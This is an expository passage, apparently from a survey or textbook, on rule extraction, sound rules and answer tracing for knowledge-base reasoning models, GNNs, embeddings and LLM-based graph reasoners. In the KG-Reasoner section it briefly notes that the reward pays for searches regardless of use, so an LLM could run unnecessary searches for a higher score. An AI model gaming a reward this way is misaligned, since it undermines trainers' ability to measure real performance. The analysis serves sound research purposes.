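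Wang and colleagues measured this gap on 12 benchmark datasets with four thresholds each, using the lowest confidence threshold that guarantees sound rules. The extracted rules never derived more than 6.25% of the facts that the model predicted, and in five of the 48 cases they derived none. The model scored every other prediction by adding up contributions that were too small on their own. A lower confidence threshold would cover more predictions, but some rules might then derive facts that the model rejects. Someone who read these rules to learn how the model works would therefore miss the basis for more than nine in ten of its predictions.

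### Rules that match the model

Adding inequalities lets rules count. The flu model corresponds exactly to

diagnose(x, y) ← contact(x, z₁), diagnose(z₁, y), contact(x, z₂), diagnose(z₂, y), z₁ ≠ z₂

provided that different names always refer to different people. Wang and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a faithful set of such rules for any DRUM model. It tries every combination of rule bodies and counts, and keeps those whose weights add up to more than the threshold. The counts have a limit, because extra matches stop mattering once one body passes the threshold by itself. With a threshold of 1.5, a body with a weight of 1 needs counts up to 2, and a body with a weight of 0.2 needs counts up to 8.

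The number of combinations makes this impractical. With 12 relations, each usable in both directions, there are 24 one-step bodies and 576 two-step bodies. If all 600 have non-zero weights, then for each relation to be predicted there are 2⁶⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁸⁰, ways just to choose which ones to include.

A method that needs less computation extracts rules for one fixed dataset. It runs the model, collects the paths behind each predicted fact, counts them by relation sequence and writes a rule that requires those counts. The rules are sound on every dataset and derive all the model's predictions on this one, but they may miss predictions on others. Extraction took less than three minutes on every benchmark. Wang and colleagues warn that the rules can be hard to interpret because they contain many conditions.

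The other approach is to restrict the model so that it can't count. Wang and colleagues tested two such versions of DRUM:

- SMDRUM keeps only the best path in each product and then adds the products' results. A faithful rule set for it needs no counting, but a rule may have to combine several bodies, as in the earlier rule that required both a symptom and contact with a patient. Extraction still takes exponential time.
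- MMDRUM also takes the largest of the products' results instead of adding them. It predicts a fact exactly when one rule with a confidence above the threshold matches, so a program can read a faithful rule set straight off the weights.

In the flu example, both versions give Alice a score of 1 whether she has met one patient or two. With a threshold of 1.5 they never predict flu, and with a threshold below 1 they predict it after a single contact.

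The next table shows how much this reduces accuracy. F1 combines precision, the share of predictions that are right, with recall, the share of true facts that the model finds. The test entities may be absent from the training data.

| F1 | Neural LP | DRUM | SMDRUM | MMDRUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR v1 | 33.5 | 74.8 | 71.0 | 68.4 |
| WN18RR v2 | 26.4 | 75.6 | 68.5 | 61.8 |
| FB15k-237 v1 | 42.6 | 45.9 | 46.0 | 46.0 |
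| NELL-995 v1 | 23.0 | 85.4 | 81.4 | 31.9 |
| NELL-995 v4 | 69.0 | 71.6 | 71.6 | 71.6 |
| Family | 93.8 | 89.4 | 90.1 | 93.1 |

On WN18RR v1, drawn from WordNet, MMDRUM scores 6.4 points lower than DRUM. Its recall is higher (68.6 against 62.2), but its precision is much lower (68.2 against 93.6), which suggests that adding up evidence mainly helped DRUM reject false facts. The worst case is NELL-995 v1, where MMDRUM finds only 19% of the true facts and DRUM finds 76%. On Family, MMDRUM scores 3.7 points higher than DRUM despite the restriction. SMDRUM's more complicated rules for Family were often irrelevant, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting.

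An extracted rule can be faithful to the model and still be false. Under one of MMDRUM's top ten rules for Family, the brother of a person's uncle is also that person's uncle, although he could be the person's father. Because the rule set is faithful, the error comes from the model, not the extraction. A developer can correct it, or at least know which predictions to doubt.

### What carries over to relation-set following

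The theorems above are about DRUM, so applying them to relation-set following is an inference. The reified KB's model for missing facts uses very similar arithmetic, since it also adds up chains of weighted relation matrices and counts paths. The main difference is that DRUM compares each score with a fixed threshold, while the reified KB ranks entities by softmax, so whether faithful rules exist for the reified KB depends on which entities count as predictions.

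If every entity with a raw score above a fixed positive threshold counts as an answer, the flu example applies unchanged, and some models have no faithful Datalog program.

The problem is worse if only the top-ranked entity counts. Suppose Alice has met two flu patients, so flu ranks first with a score of 2. If three measles patients whom she has met are added to the KB, measles ranks first with 3, and the model no longer predicts flu. A Datalog rule that derived flu would still derive it, because adding facts never cancels a Datalog conclusion. Since it is always possible to add enough patients with a rival illness, no Datalog rule for this relation would be sound. Allowing inequalities in the rules wouldn't help, because a rule would have to compare two counts that can both grow without limit. A cut-off on the softmax share has the same problem, since each entity's share depends on all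 the others' scores.

The problem disappears if every entity with a non-zero score counts as an answer. By Claim 1, only the existence of a path then matters, so a faithful rule set is the list of relation paths with non-zero weights. The weights must be non-negative, and exactly zero for unwanted relations. This approach suits questions about stored facts, where the right path leads to exactly the right answers. It works less well for predicting missing facts, because an entity reached by one unreliable path would count as much as one with strong support.

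### Sound rules and graph neural networks

Graph neural networks (GNNs) also predict missing facts, with the same trade-off between counting and simple rules. Each layer of a GNN computes a new vector for every entity by multiplying each neighbour's vector by a learned matrix for the relation that links the two, then combining the results. After the last layer, the network predicts a fact if the corresponding number reaches a threshold.

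*Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* (Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2024) summarizes two earlier results by Tena Cucala and others for GNNs with no negative weights. If the network keeps only the largest value among each node's neighbours, an ordinary Datalog program can match it exactly. If it can also sum these values, the program needs inequalities, as with DRUM.

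Most GNNs have negative weights. Suppose such a GNN raises Alice's flu score for each flu patient she has met and lowers it for each healthy contact. The rule "contact with a flu patient means flu" is then unsound, because Alice can have met a flu patient and still score below the threshold if she has enough healthy contacts. Morris and colleagues prove that if adding facts of some kind can lower an output without limit in this way, no Datalog rule for that output is sound.

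They trained R-GCN, a widely used GNN that in their version sums the values of each node's neighbours, on data built with known rules. In every experiment, all of R-GCN's outputs had this property, so the trained networks provably had no sound rules. The table compares R-GCN with a version whose negative weights were all set to zero during training. "Rules recovered" is the share of the ordinary rules used to build the data that were sound for the network.

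| Data | R-GCN accuracy | Rules recovered | Accuracy without negative weights | Rules recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet with many consequences of simple rules | 99.66 | 0% | 99.67 | 98% |
| Freebase with many consequences of simple rules | 98.87 | 0% | 99.67 | 52% |
| WordNet with simple rules and rules with exceptions | 89.0 | 0% | 66.9 | 52% |

The simple rules had the form "if R links x to y, then S links x to y". R-GCN got nearly every test fact right without learning any of them as a rule that always holds, so high accuracy is weak evidence that a network has learned the rules behind its data. But a single counterexample makes a rule unsound, even one that needs an implausible number of extra neighbours, so R-GCN may still follow the rules on most realistic data.

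Removing negative weights lowers accuracy only slightly when the data follow simple rules, but it lowers accuracy a lot when the rules have exceptions, such as "R implies T unless y has an S link". A network that can only add evidence can't represent the exception. Morris and colleagues also tried setting only the smallest weights to zero. On the data with exceptions, accuracy fell step by step from 89.0 to 69.6 as the share of recovered rules rose from 0% to 30%.

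#### Networks that average

Many GNNs average their neighbours' values instead of adding them. *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* (Morris and Horrocks, 2025) studies these networks, again without negative weights. One such network predicts a property for an entity exactly when at least half its neighbours have that property. First-order logic, which is much more expressive than Datalog, can't express this condition, so no set of first-order rules is faithful to that network. Each prediction still has a sound rule that explains it, though the rule may have to describe much of the entity's neighbourhood.

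Averaging also limits which general rules can be sound. Suppose a network predicts flu for someone who has met three flu patients. Adding a thousand healthy contacts brings the average close to zero, so the network may no longer predict flu. Morris and Horrocks consider a broad class of rules whose conclusions still hold when new facts are added. They prove that any sound rule in this class reduces to simpler ones that ignore the neighbours' properties and check only the entity's own properties and whether it has at least one link of certain kinds.

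This restriction affects results in practice. On WordNet data built with rules such as "if x is similar to y, then y is similar to x", the averaging network classified every test fact correctly but had a mean of only 0.4 sound rules of the kind tested. Morris and colleagues had found that all the rules used to build this dataset were sound for the adding network. Morris and Horrocks suggest adding or taking the maximum when a user needs provably sound rules.

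The sound rules they did find revealed errors that the test scores did not show. On LUBM, an artificial university KB, the network reached an F1 of 91.9, yet one of its sound rules was that everything is a publication. Publications in LUBM have no incoming links, so the network had learned to predict "publication" by default. Because its weights can only add evidence, no further fact could cancel that prediction. On a Freebase dataset, the networks had an average of 29 such rules with no conditions.

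### Richer rules and rules without extraction

Neural LP and DRUM learn rules that form a single chain from x to y. *GLIDR* (Johnson, Kerce and Fekri, 2025) learns rules that can also branch and form loops. It gives each variable in a rule a vector of weights over candidate entities and repeatedly lowers the weights of candidates that don't fit the rule's conditions. Where several conditions meet, it takes the smallest value, so one unmet condition rules out a candidate. Each weight stays between 0 and 1, so GLIDR can't count paths once every condition has settled on a single relation.

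During training, however, each condition is a weighted mixture of relations. To extract a rule, Johnson and colleagues keep the most heavily weighted relations for each condition until they cover 25% of the total weight. If this leaves more than one relation, they join them with "or". The table compares Hits@1 before and after extraction:

| Hits@1 | Family | Kinships | UMLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLIDR with its trained weights | 93.2 | 73.5 | 87.8 |
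| Rules extracted from GLIDR | 68.4 | 61.7 | 71.2 |
| DRUM with its trained weights | 91.0 | 46.0 | 66.0 |

The extracted rules still beat DRUM on Kinships, a set of Aboriginal Australian family terms, and on the medical KB UMLS. But they score 12 to 25 points lower than the model they came from, so they don't reproduce its rankings. One extracted rule for *niece* requires y to be x's aunt or uncle and also someone's brother, which rules out aunts. Johnson and colleagues read this as a compromise between a rule for aunts and a rule for uncles. GLIDR is also slow, because it has to test each possible answer separately. Ranking the answers for FB15k-237 took about 40 hours on four GPUs. GLIDR's Hits@1 on that dataset was 18.6, compared with 25.5 for DRUM.

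Extraction is unnecessary if the network makes its predictions with discrete rules from the start. *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) does this with FLARE, mostly for tabular data rather than KBs. Each condition in a FLARE rule uses exactly one variable and one label, such as "age is young". During training, FLARE predicts with these rules but takes gradients from a smoother version of the model. On 42 datasets, it beat the other rule learners by about 8 to 12 points of class-averaged F1 and came within about 1 point of gradient-boosted trees, a strong standard method.

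The rules extracted from FLARE are exactly the ones it uses, but a reader can't work out its predictions from the rules alone. Each rule adds or subtracts points for each class, and FLARE predicts the class with the most points. For one person in a census dataset, the label "not in family" adds 1.79 points towards an income of at most $50,000, a postgraduate degree subtracts 0.73, and dozens of other rules also contribute. The points matter more than the choice of rules. When Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez generated rules at random and trained only their points, the result was more accurate than every published differentiable rule learner they tested.

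## Tracing a single answer, and what that shows about trust

An explanation of a single answer only has to account for one run on one knowledge base, while a faithful rule set has to match the model on every possible dataset, which extracted rules often don't. If the model follows stored relations, its calculation can serve as the explanation.

### Tracing a wrong answer

This example adds two true triples, (Quentin Tarantino, wrote, True Romance) and (True Romance, stars, Christian Slater), to the five-entity film KB. The question is "Who acted in films that Tarantino directed?" The system returns every actor with a weight above 0.5, which gives Travolta, Jackson and Slater. Slater is a wrong answer because Tony Scott directed True Romance.

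An inspector can start with the relation weights. At hop one the network gave *directed* 0.3 and *wrote* 0.7, and at hop two it gave *stars* 1. Cohen and colleagues call their models' learned functions interpretable for this reason: each one produces a weighted set of named relations. The inspector can also print the entity set after hop one, which is Pulp Fiction (1.0), True Romance (0.7) and Jackie Brown (0.3). The reified KB computes a weight for every triple on the way to each result, so these are available too:

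| Hop | Triple | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tarantino, directed, Pulp Fiction | 0.3 |
| 1 | Tarantino, directed, Jackie Brown | 0.3 |
| 1 | Tarantino, wrote, Pulp Fiction | 0.7 |
| 1 | Tarantino, wrote, True Romance | 0.7 |
| 2 | Pulp Fiction, stars, Travolta | 1.0 |
| 2 | Pulp Fiction, stars, Jackson | 1.0 |
| 2 | Jackie Brown, stars, Jackson | 0.3 |
| 2 | True Romance, stars, Slater | 0.7 |

Only one triple at hop two leads to Slater. It starts from True Romance, and only one triple at hop one leads there. Both triples are true, so the mistake is the network's weight of 0.7 on *wrote*, not the KB. If the network had put all its weight on *directed* and Slater had still appeared, the trace would have led to a false triple such as (Quentin Tarantino, directed, True Romance), and an editor could have removed it.

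The entity sets also help explain why an answer is missing. Uma Thurman is absent from the final set, but Pulp Fiction has a weight of 1.0 after the first hop, so the *stars* triple linking them must be missing.

A model can give a wrong answer even when every relation and triple in the trace is correct, as when it names Robert Downey Jr. as his own co-star.

### Deleting a triple and running the question again

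A program that prints traces can have bugs or leave things out, so the trace needs checking. The inspector can delete a triple, rerun the question and compare the results. In this model the relation weights depend only on the question, so the deletion doesn't change them or require retraining. Because each actor's weight is a sum over paths, deleting a triple should lower it by exactly the total contribution of the paths that use that triple.

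| Deleted triple | Travolta | Jackson | Slater |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Tarantino, directed, Pulp Fiction | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Tarantino, wrote, Pulp Fiction | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Tarantino, wrote, True Romance | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Jackie Brown, stars, Jackson | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The check also shows a problem with a correct answer: the system got Travolta right mainly by looking up who wrote Pulp Fiction. He still passes the threshold of 0.5 without the film's *directed* triple, but not without its *wrote* triple.

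The last row shows why an inspector should compare weights as well as answers. Jackson remains an answer after the deletion, although the deleted triple had contributed 0.3 to his weight. As Nasir, Saeed and colleagues note in *OntoKG-EQ* (2026), removing one fact does not necessarily overturn a result if another branch supports it well enough. Comparing weights can also miss a contribution if a model caps them at 1, as TransferNet does. Jackson would then score 1 both before and after the deletion.

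### Explaining what an embedding predicts

An answer from a KB embedding is harder to trace. Anyone can recompute a TransE score, but the vector coordinates have no labeled meanings and the calculation uses no stored triples. The triples influence the score only through training, which uses them to adjust the vectors. Explanation methods for embeddings therefore look for the training triples that most affected a prediction.

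*Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions* (Lonardi, Badreddine and colleagues, 2025) defines two kinds of explanation. A necessary explanation is the smallest set of training triples that, when removed before retraining, lowers the prediction's rank the most. A sufficient explanation is the smallest set that would preserve the prediction's rank if the model were trained on that set alone.

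Finding either by brute force is impractical. Lawrence, Sztyler and Niepert (2020), in *Explaining Neural Matrix Factorization with Gradient Rollback*, needed about 15 minutes to train one model on FB15k-237. Retraining it once for each of its 270,000 training triples would take more than seven years on one GPU. The practical methods use shortcuts:

| Method | How it chooses triples |
|---|---|
| CRIAGE | Estimates the effect of removing each triple that has the same object as the prediction |
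| Data Poisoning | Uses the gradient of the score to find triples whose removal should lower it most |
| AnyBURL Explainer | Learns rules from the KB and selects triples that those rules use to derive the prediction |
| Kelpie | Retrains a stand-in for the subject without various sets of up to four of its triples |
| Gradient Rollback | Subtracts the changes that each triple made to the vectors during training |
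| KGEPrisma | Looks for patterns around training triples whose vectors are close to the prediction's |

Gradient Rollback records how far each training triple has moved each vector. Suppose each vector has one number, and DistMult multiplies a subject of 1.5, a relation of 1 and an object of 2 to get a score of 3. If one triple's updates raised the subject by 0.5 in total, the method subtracts that 0.5, recomputes the score as 1 × 1 × 2 = 2, and attributes the difference of 1 to that triple. This is an approximation, because without that triple the later updates would have been different. Lawrence and colleagues prove that its expected error is smaller than a known bound on how much a model can change when one triple is left out of training.

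They also write that the record is about as large as the model, but for FB15k-237 it is much larger. Three vectors for each of the 270,000 triples make 810,000 vectors, while the model has fewer than 15,000.

*From Latent to Lucid* (Wehner, Iliopoulou and colleagues, 2024) introduced KGEPrisma, which works from the trained vectors. It finds the 40 training triples closest to the prediction, keeps the entity pairs linked by the predicted relation, and makes false pairs by swapping in random entities. It then lists the patterns of relations around each pair and fits a simple model to find which patterns best separate the true pairs from the false ones.

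In one example from Wehner and colleagues, DistMult predicts that the actor Jesse Eisenberg's net worth is measured in US dollars. KGEPrisma explains this prediction by his appearances in *The Social Network* and other films with budgets in dollars. It can present the pattern as a general rule, as these particular films, or as an analogy with a similar person. The AnyBURL Explainer instead pointed to an award nomination that Eisenberg shared with Bill Hader. Wehner and colleagues say that explanation is not sensible, but they are judging how convincing it is to people. Shared nominations could well have pulled the two actors' vectors together.

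### Removing the facts and retraining

The usual test for these methods is to delete the triples in an explanation, retrain the model from scratch and see whether the prediction gets worse. Lawrence and colleagues ran this test on DistMult's top answers to 100 FB15k-237 queries. For comparison, they also deleted randomly chosen neighbouring triples. The figures are percentages of predictions.

| Triples deleted | Probability fell, Gradient Rollback | Probability fell, random | Top answer changed, Gradient Rollback | Top answer changed, random |
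|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77 | 59 | 38 | 35 |
| 10 | 82 | 67 | 58 | 45 |
| All with a positive influence | 96 | 83 | 85 | 59 |

Gradient Rollback clearly finds triples that affect the probability. But deleting its top choice changed the answer about as often as deleting a random neighbour, and slightly less often with ComplEx (65% against 69%). It did better on Nations, a much smaller KB, where deleting its top choice changed DistMult's answer in 38% of cases, compared with 18% for a random neighbour. On FB15k-237, deleting every triple with a positive influence has a large effect, but there are about 2,900 such triples per prediction on average, too many for anyone to read as an explanation.

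Wehner and colleagues started with 30 FB15k-237 facts that each model ranked first. They repeated the test ten times and included a control in which they retrained on unchanged data. The table gives the percentage of facts still ranked first, so a lower number means the deleted triples mattered more.

| What they deleted | TransE | DistMult | ConvE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | 78 | 71 |
| A random path near the prediction | 93 | 51 | 64 |
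| AnyBURL Explainer's triples | 92 | 25 | 16 |
| Data Poisoning's triples | 92 | 26 | 22 |
| Kelpie's triples | 90 | 27 | 30 |
| KGEPrisma's triples (best version) | 91 | 0 | 0 |

Every method beats random deletion on average for DistMult and ConvE, though results varied a lot between runs. No method clearly beats it for TransE. Wehner and colleagues found that the facts TransE ranked first were mostly links from an entity to itself, such as Kansas City to Kansas City, which the model can memorize without using any neighbouring facts.

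KGEPrisma's zeros aren't decisive, because the comparison doesn't hold the number of deleted triples constant. The protocol deletes every triple that fits KGEPrisma's chosen pattern, while Kelpie selects at most four. Lonardi and colleagues argue that an explanation should count as better only if it has more effect without being longer, or is shorter without having less effect.

Their own test was less favourable to these methods. They took 50 correct facts that ComplEx ranked first on FB15k-237, deleted the triples each method gave as an explanation, and retrained. Kelpie deleted an average of 3.9 triples per fact, and 72% of the facts were still ranked first. The other methods deleted one triple each, and between 80% (Data Poisoning) and 96% (CRIAGE) of the facts stayed first. A fact can stay first because the method picked the wrong triples or because other triples also support it. The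 test doesn't distinguish these cases, whereas a trace through stored triples would list the other branches.

#### Models that change between training runs

Retraining an embedding model can also change its answers. In the control row of the table above, retraining DistMult on the same data moved 22% of its correct predictions out of first place. In *Link Prediction or Perdition*, Méroué, Gandon and Monnin (2026) measured this instability for seven kinds of embedding model by training each one five times with different random seeds. For most combinations of model and dataset, two runs gave different top answers to roughly 40% of queries. TransE was steadier, with up to 20% differing. The mean reciprocal rank hardly reflected this instability, varying by no more than about 0.002 on FB15k-237.

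Changing only the order of the triples, or only the starting vectors, had an effect of about the same size. Training with identical seeds on a different type of GPU did too. Combining the predictions of several trained models by voting reduced the disagreement but didn't remove it.

An explanation of an embedding's prediction therefore applies to one trained copy of the model, and a changed answer after deletion means little without a control. In Lonardi and colleagues' test, CRIAGE's result can serve as a rough control. Only 2 of the 50 facts lost first place after CRIAGE's deletions, so retraining alone probably had little effect there. Kelpie's deletions therefore probably caused most of the 14 losses that followed them.

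*KGExplainer* (2024) avoids full retraining, on the grounds that removing one entity and its facts barely changes vectors trained on the whole graph. It retrains only the vectors of entities within two hops of the prediction, and freezes those of relations and of entities just outside that area. Lonardi and colleagues object that the frozen vectors still contain information from the rest of the KB, so this method can't show that the selected triples are sufficient on their own.

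Kelpie's test for sufficiency has a different weakness. It copies a subject's triples to ten other entities and checks whether they get the same prediction, so it misses any part of an explanation that doesn't mention the subject. Suppose a KB places Paris in Île-de-France, Île-de-France in France, and France in Europe, and a model predicts that Paris is a city in Europe. All three triples together are a sufficient explanation, but Kelpie returns only the first because the other two don't mention Paris.

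A fair comparison with stored triples also has to consider what each kind of explanation covers. A trace explains a run of a finished model, while these methods try to explain the effects of training. The trace can't explain why the film model learned to give *wrote* 0.7, because that is also a question about training.

### From an exact hop to a trustworthy system

The case for trusting a model that follows stored relations goes roughly like this:

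1. A hop returns exactly the entities that the chosen relations link to the starting set.
2. A record of the weights, sets and triples is therefore a faithful explanation of the hop.
3. An inspector can use that record to find the cause of a wrong answer.
4. Someone can then correct the cause.
5. The system therefore deserves more trust than one that nobody can inspect in this way.

Claim 1 establishes that the hop is exact as long as no weight is negative. But the record is a faithful explanation even without Claim 1, because it consists of the numbers that produced the result. For example, when a negative weight on *wrote* removes Pulp Fiction from the films Tarantino directed, the record shows the two contributions cancelling.

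#### The part that reads the question

The record begins with the relation weights and doesn't include how they were produced. How much an inspector can learn about that depends on the text encoder. Cohen and colleagues' MetaQA model averages word vectors, so each relation's weight is an exact sum of one contribution per word. An inspector could find, for example, that the word "films" contributed most of the weight on *wrote*. But that contribution would still come from learned numbers that have no names.

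RoBERTa and BERT don't allow this exact split, because they adjust each word's vector to the words around it. The models with better scores on WebQuestionsSP use these encoders, which makes them somewhat harder to inspect.

#### Finding the cause

A short path with one heavily weighted relation per hop is easy to read, but it can be spurious and reach the right answer by chance. In the Slater example, the reader has to notice that the question was not about *wrote*.

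Mixtures of long paths are much harder to trace. In Cohen and colleagues' model for missing facts, a chain of six hops can follow or skip each hop, which gives 64 combinations. Each hop mixes up to 200 relations, so three such chains contain about 2 × 10¹⁴ weighted relation sequences. Most of these match no stored triples for a given subject, and a program can list the heaviest of those that do. But the list may leave out most of the score, just as the rules extracted from DRUM missed most of its predictions. A trace should therefore include the share of the answer's weight that comes from the listed paths.

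Explanations can be incomplete even without a neural network. Nasir and colleagues' system answers fixed analytical questions with ordinary database queries and attaches supporting facts to each result. They tested each condition against the whole graph, the facts declared as its support, and the explanation delivered to the user. In a replay of financial data, the evidence for 2 of 21 findings omitted the trading volumes needed to establish them, but all 21 passed after repairs.

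#### True sources and soft answers

Even a complete trace shows only that the KB contains a triple, not that the triple is true. Nasir and colleagues check truth separately by going back to the original sources, where they found scaling errors in the financial data. They also recomputed hospital waiting times in England for 532 providers, and all of them matched the publisher's workbook. One further provider had no data, so they marked it as unavailable, since entering zero would have created a false fact. Embeddings have the same limitation. Lonardi and colleagues note that an explanation may show which drug interaction raised a prediction's score, but only laboratory work can show whether the treatment helps.

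Sun and colleagues, who built the EmQL system, warn of risks in combining the two approaches. The KB may contain misinformation, and the generalizations learned from it may be wrong or biased. Replacing exact queries with soft ones could also leave people unsure whether an answer comes from reliable stored facts, from sound reasoning over those facts, or from noise. The researchers recommend audit trails so that the people affected by a prediction can get an explanation and challenge it.

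EmQL could supply part of such a trail, because a developer could save the triples that each hop retrieves. However, a triple can get a high softmax score because it is close to the query vector, and that closeness doesn't correspond to any stored fact. The trail would therefore have to mark every place where the system accepted a similar entity or relation instead of the exact one.

#### Making the correction

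If a false triple caused the wrong answer, a model that follows stored relations is easier to correct. Deleting the triple changes the next answer without affecting any question whose paths don't use it. Removing the triple from an embedding requires retraining, and Méroué and colleagues' results suggest that this would also change many unrelated answers.

A wrong relation weight is harder to correct. The linear map that gave *wrote* a weight of 0.7 is also used for every other question with similar words, so changing it for "directed" could cause wrong answers to questions about writers. A developer can override the weight for one question, but a lasting fix requires more training data and new tests.

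### Interpretable by design

Cynthia Rudin makes the best-known case for choosing models that people can read directly. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that a separate explanation can't match a black box perfectly, because if it did, it could replace the black box. An explanation that is sometimes wrong gives people a reason to distrust both the explanation and the model. She also argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate, especially on structured data with meaningful features.

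The experiments on KBs support her in some cases. TransferNet scored perfectly on MetaQA's two-hop and three-hop questions, so its interpretable hops did not reduce accuracy there. The results for predicting missing facts are mixed. The most readable version of DRUM did better than the original on the Family dataset but far worse on one version of NELL-995.

Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) raised one objection before Rudin's paper appeared. It argues that no type of model is interpretable in itself, and that a very large linear model or rule list can be less transparent than a compact neural network. The model with 2 × 10¹⁴ relation sequences is a good example, because it has too many sequences for anyone to read even though every step is simple and named. Jacovi and Goldberg consider perfect faithfulness unrealistic for most models and propose measuring degrees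 of it instead. On that view, Gradient Rollback's top triple is useful evidence about a prediction's probability on FB15k-237 but poor evidence about what would change the answer.

### Whether people catch more errors

A faithful trace may still not help anyone. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Jingyi Sun (2026) treats usefulness as separate from faithfulness and plausibility. Usefulness needs its own test, with people doing a task.

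There is little direct evidence for KB traces. Nasir and colleagues collected ratings that measured only which explanations participants preferred, and they describe the benefit to human auditors as untested. Lonardi and colleagues call for human evaluation of embedding explanations as well.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), a study from another field, gives a reason for caution. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. People who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing when it made a large mistake. The researchers suggest that the extra information overloaded them.

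A similar experiment on KB traces would be easy to build, because researchers can plant errors with known causes. Some answers could be wrong because of a false triple and others because of a wrong relation, as with Slater. Half the participants would see only the answers, and the other half would also see the traces. Researchers would measure how many wrong answers each group catches, how many right answers it rejects, and how often people who see a trace identify the planted cause.

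## Language models that choose the path

In relation-set following, a small network interprets the question. Many recent systems instead use a large language model (LLM), which proposes a relation or a whole path, while a database looks up the matching triples. The LLM interprets English far better than an average of word vectors does. But it has also learned many facts from its training text, so it may produce the right answer without using the path it shows.

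### Planning, constraining and exploring

*Reasoning on Graphs* (RoG), which Luo, Li and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses an LLM to plan a path before retrieving any facts. For the question "Who acted in films that Tarantino directed?", the LLM writes one or more relation paths, such as *directed* followed by *stars*. A search program follows each path from Tarantino and collects the matching chains of triples. The LLM then takes those chains as text and writes the answer. The search is exact, but the LLM can plan a path that the KB doesn't contain, or give an answer that includes an actor the search didn't return.

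Graph-Constrained Reasoning (GCR), a later system from the same group, prevents an LLM from writing paths that aren't in the KB. An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking each from a list of candidates with probabilities. GCR collects the stored paths around the question's entity and arranges them in a prefix tree, where paths that begin alike share a branch. While the LLM writes a path, GCR assigns zero probability to any token that would take the path outside the tree. In the five-entity film KB, the LLM can continue "Tarantino, directed" only with Pulp Fiction or Jackie Brown, and "Jackie Brown, stars" only with Jackson.

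The LLM therefore can't generate a path that says Travolta stars in Jackie Brown. It also can't generate one for Pam Grier, who does star in the film, because this small KB lacks that triple. The tree doesn't ensure that a path is relevant, since "Tarantino, wrote, Pulp Fiction, stars, Travolta" is also a stored path. A second LLM reads several of these paths and writes the final answer without any restriction, so the answer may include claims that the KB doesn't support.

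Wang and Yu (2026), in *KG-Reasoner*, have the LLM explore the KB while it reasons:

1. The LLM writes out its reasoning and names an entity to search for.
2. A database query returns the triples that have this entity as subject or object.
3. A separately trained graph neural network scores the entities in those triples for relevance to the question and keeps the best few.
4. The program inserts the results into the LLM's reasoning. The LLM then continues, or tells the search tool to return to an earlier entity and try another branch.
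5. When the LLM judges that it has enough facts, it writes the answer.

Wang and Yu first fine-tune the LLM on worked examples, some with deliberate errors followed by corrections. Reinforcement learning comes next. The LLM attempts each question several times, and training makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely. With n for the number of searches,

reward = min(0.5n, 0.8) + 0.5 if the format is correct + 1 if the answer is correct

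In the correct format, a right answer after two searches earns 2.3, a right answer from memory earns 1.5, and a wrong answer after two searches earns 1.3. The first term rewards searching, whether or not the LLM uses the results. An LLM that can already recall the answer could run two unnecessary searches and get 2.3 instead of 1.5.

KG-Reasoner reached a Hits@1 of 93.2 on WebQuestionsSP and 78.1 on ComplexWebQuestions, a harder set with questions of up to four hops. The same LLM scored 82.1 and 67.7 in an older design that calls it separately at each step. KG-Reasoner's ability to go back to earlier entities accounts for only 1.3 and 2.9 points of the difference. Some of the rest may come from its training rather than its continuous reasoning.

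### Where the gradient stops

An LLM's token probabilities change smoothly with its weights, but picking one token and querying a database are discrete steps. Training on known answers therefore can't adjust the choice of relations as directly as it does in relation-set following.

| System | What chooses the relations | What follows them | What gives the answer | How known answers train the choice |
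|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation-set following | Small network | Matrix multiplication | The last hop | Gradient through every hop |
| RoG | LLM | Search program | LLM | Example paths that reach them |
| GCR | LLM, within stored paths | Prefix tree | LLM | Example paths that reach them |
| KG-Reasoner | LLM and graph neural network | Database | LLM | Rewards |

RoG's training targets are the shortest paths from the question's entity to the known answers. These paths can again be spurious, because Travolta is two hops from Tarantino through *wrote* as well as through *directed*. KG-Reasoner's reward covers a whole attempt and doesn't indicate which search went wrong.

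A hard choice removes the unwanted paths that a softmax leaves with small weights. Each relation is either in the path or not, so Claim 1 applies to the lookup without a threshold. The LLM can also use the relations' names. The reified KB's network represents *directed* and *wrote* as two positions in a vector, while an LLM has been trained on a lot of text containing both words. It can therefore favor *directed* even when the answers fit both relations.

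This preference can also mislead. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Internalized Rule Language Model for Faithful Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, argue that LLMs select evidence by what sounds plausible rather than by what the KB supports. In their example, an LLM predicting where a film was released favours the idea that films from one company appear in the same region over a rule the KB supports, which links the film's language to the places where people speak it. It also tends to pass over relations named with codes instead of readable words. To address this when predicting missing facts, they have the LLM write rules and a separate reasoner execute them and return a score.

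LLMs also take a lot of computation. The maps in Cohen and colleagues' model for Freebase questions have roughly 79,000 learned values, while the LLM in KG-Reasoner has 30 billion.

### A differentiable layer in front of an LLM

NeuroSymActive, the system by Fu and colleagues that can ask people for help, lets gradients pass through its choice of relations. It adds random noise to the logarithms of the relations' probabilities, divides the sums by a temperature and applies a softmax. A temperature of 0.1 gave the best results. At that temperature, without the noise, probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 would become weights of 0.9998 and 0.0002, so nearly all the weight would go to one relation.

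A layer of soft rules then scores each path. Each rule has a learned confidence, which the layer can multiply by how well the path meets the rule's conditions. For example, a confidence of 0.9 and a match of 0.8 give 0.72. A neural encoder also produces a vector for the path, and a learned gate mixes this with the output of the rules. The LLM receives the mixture as a few artificial word vectors. Its weights stay fixed, but gradients from errors in its answers pass back through those vectors to the rules and the choice of relations.

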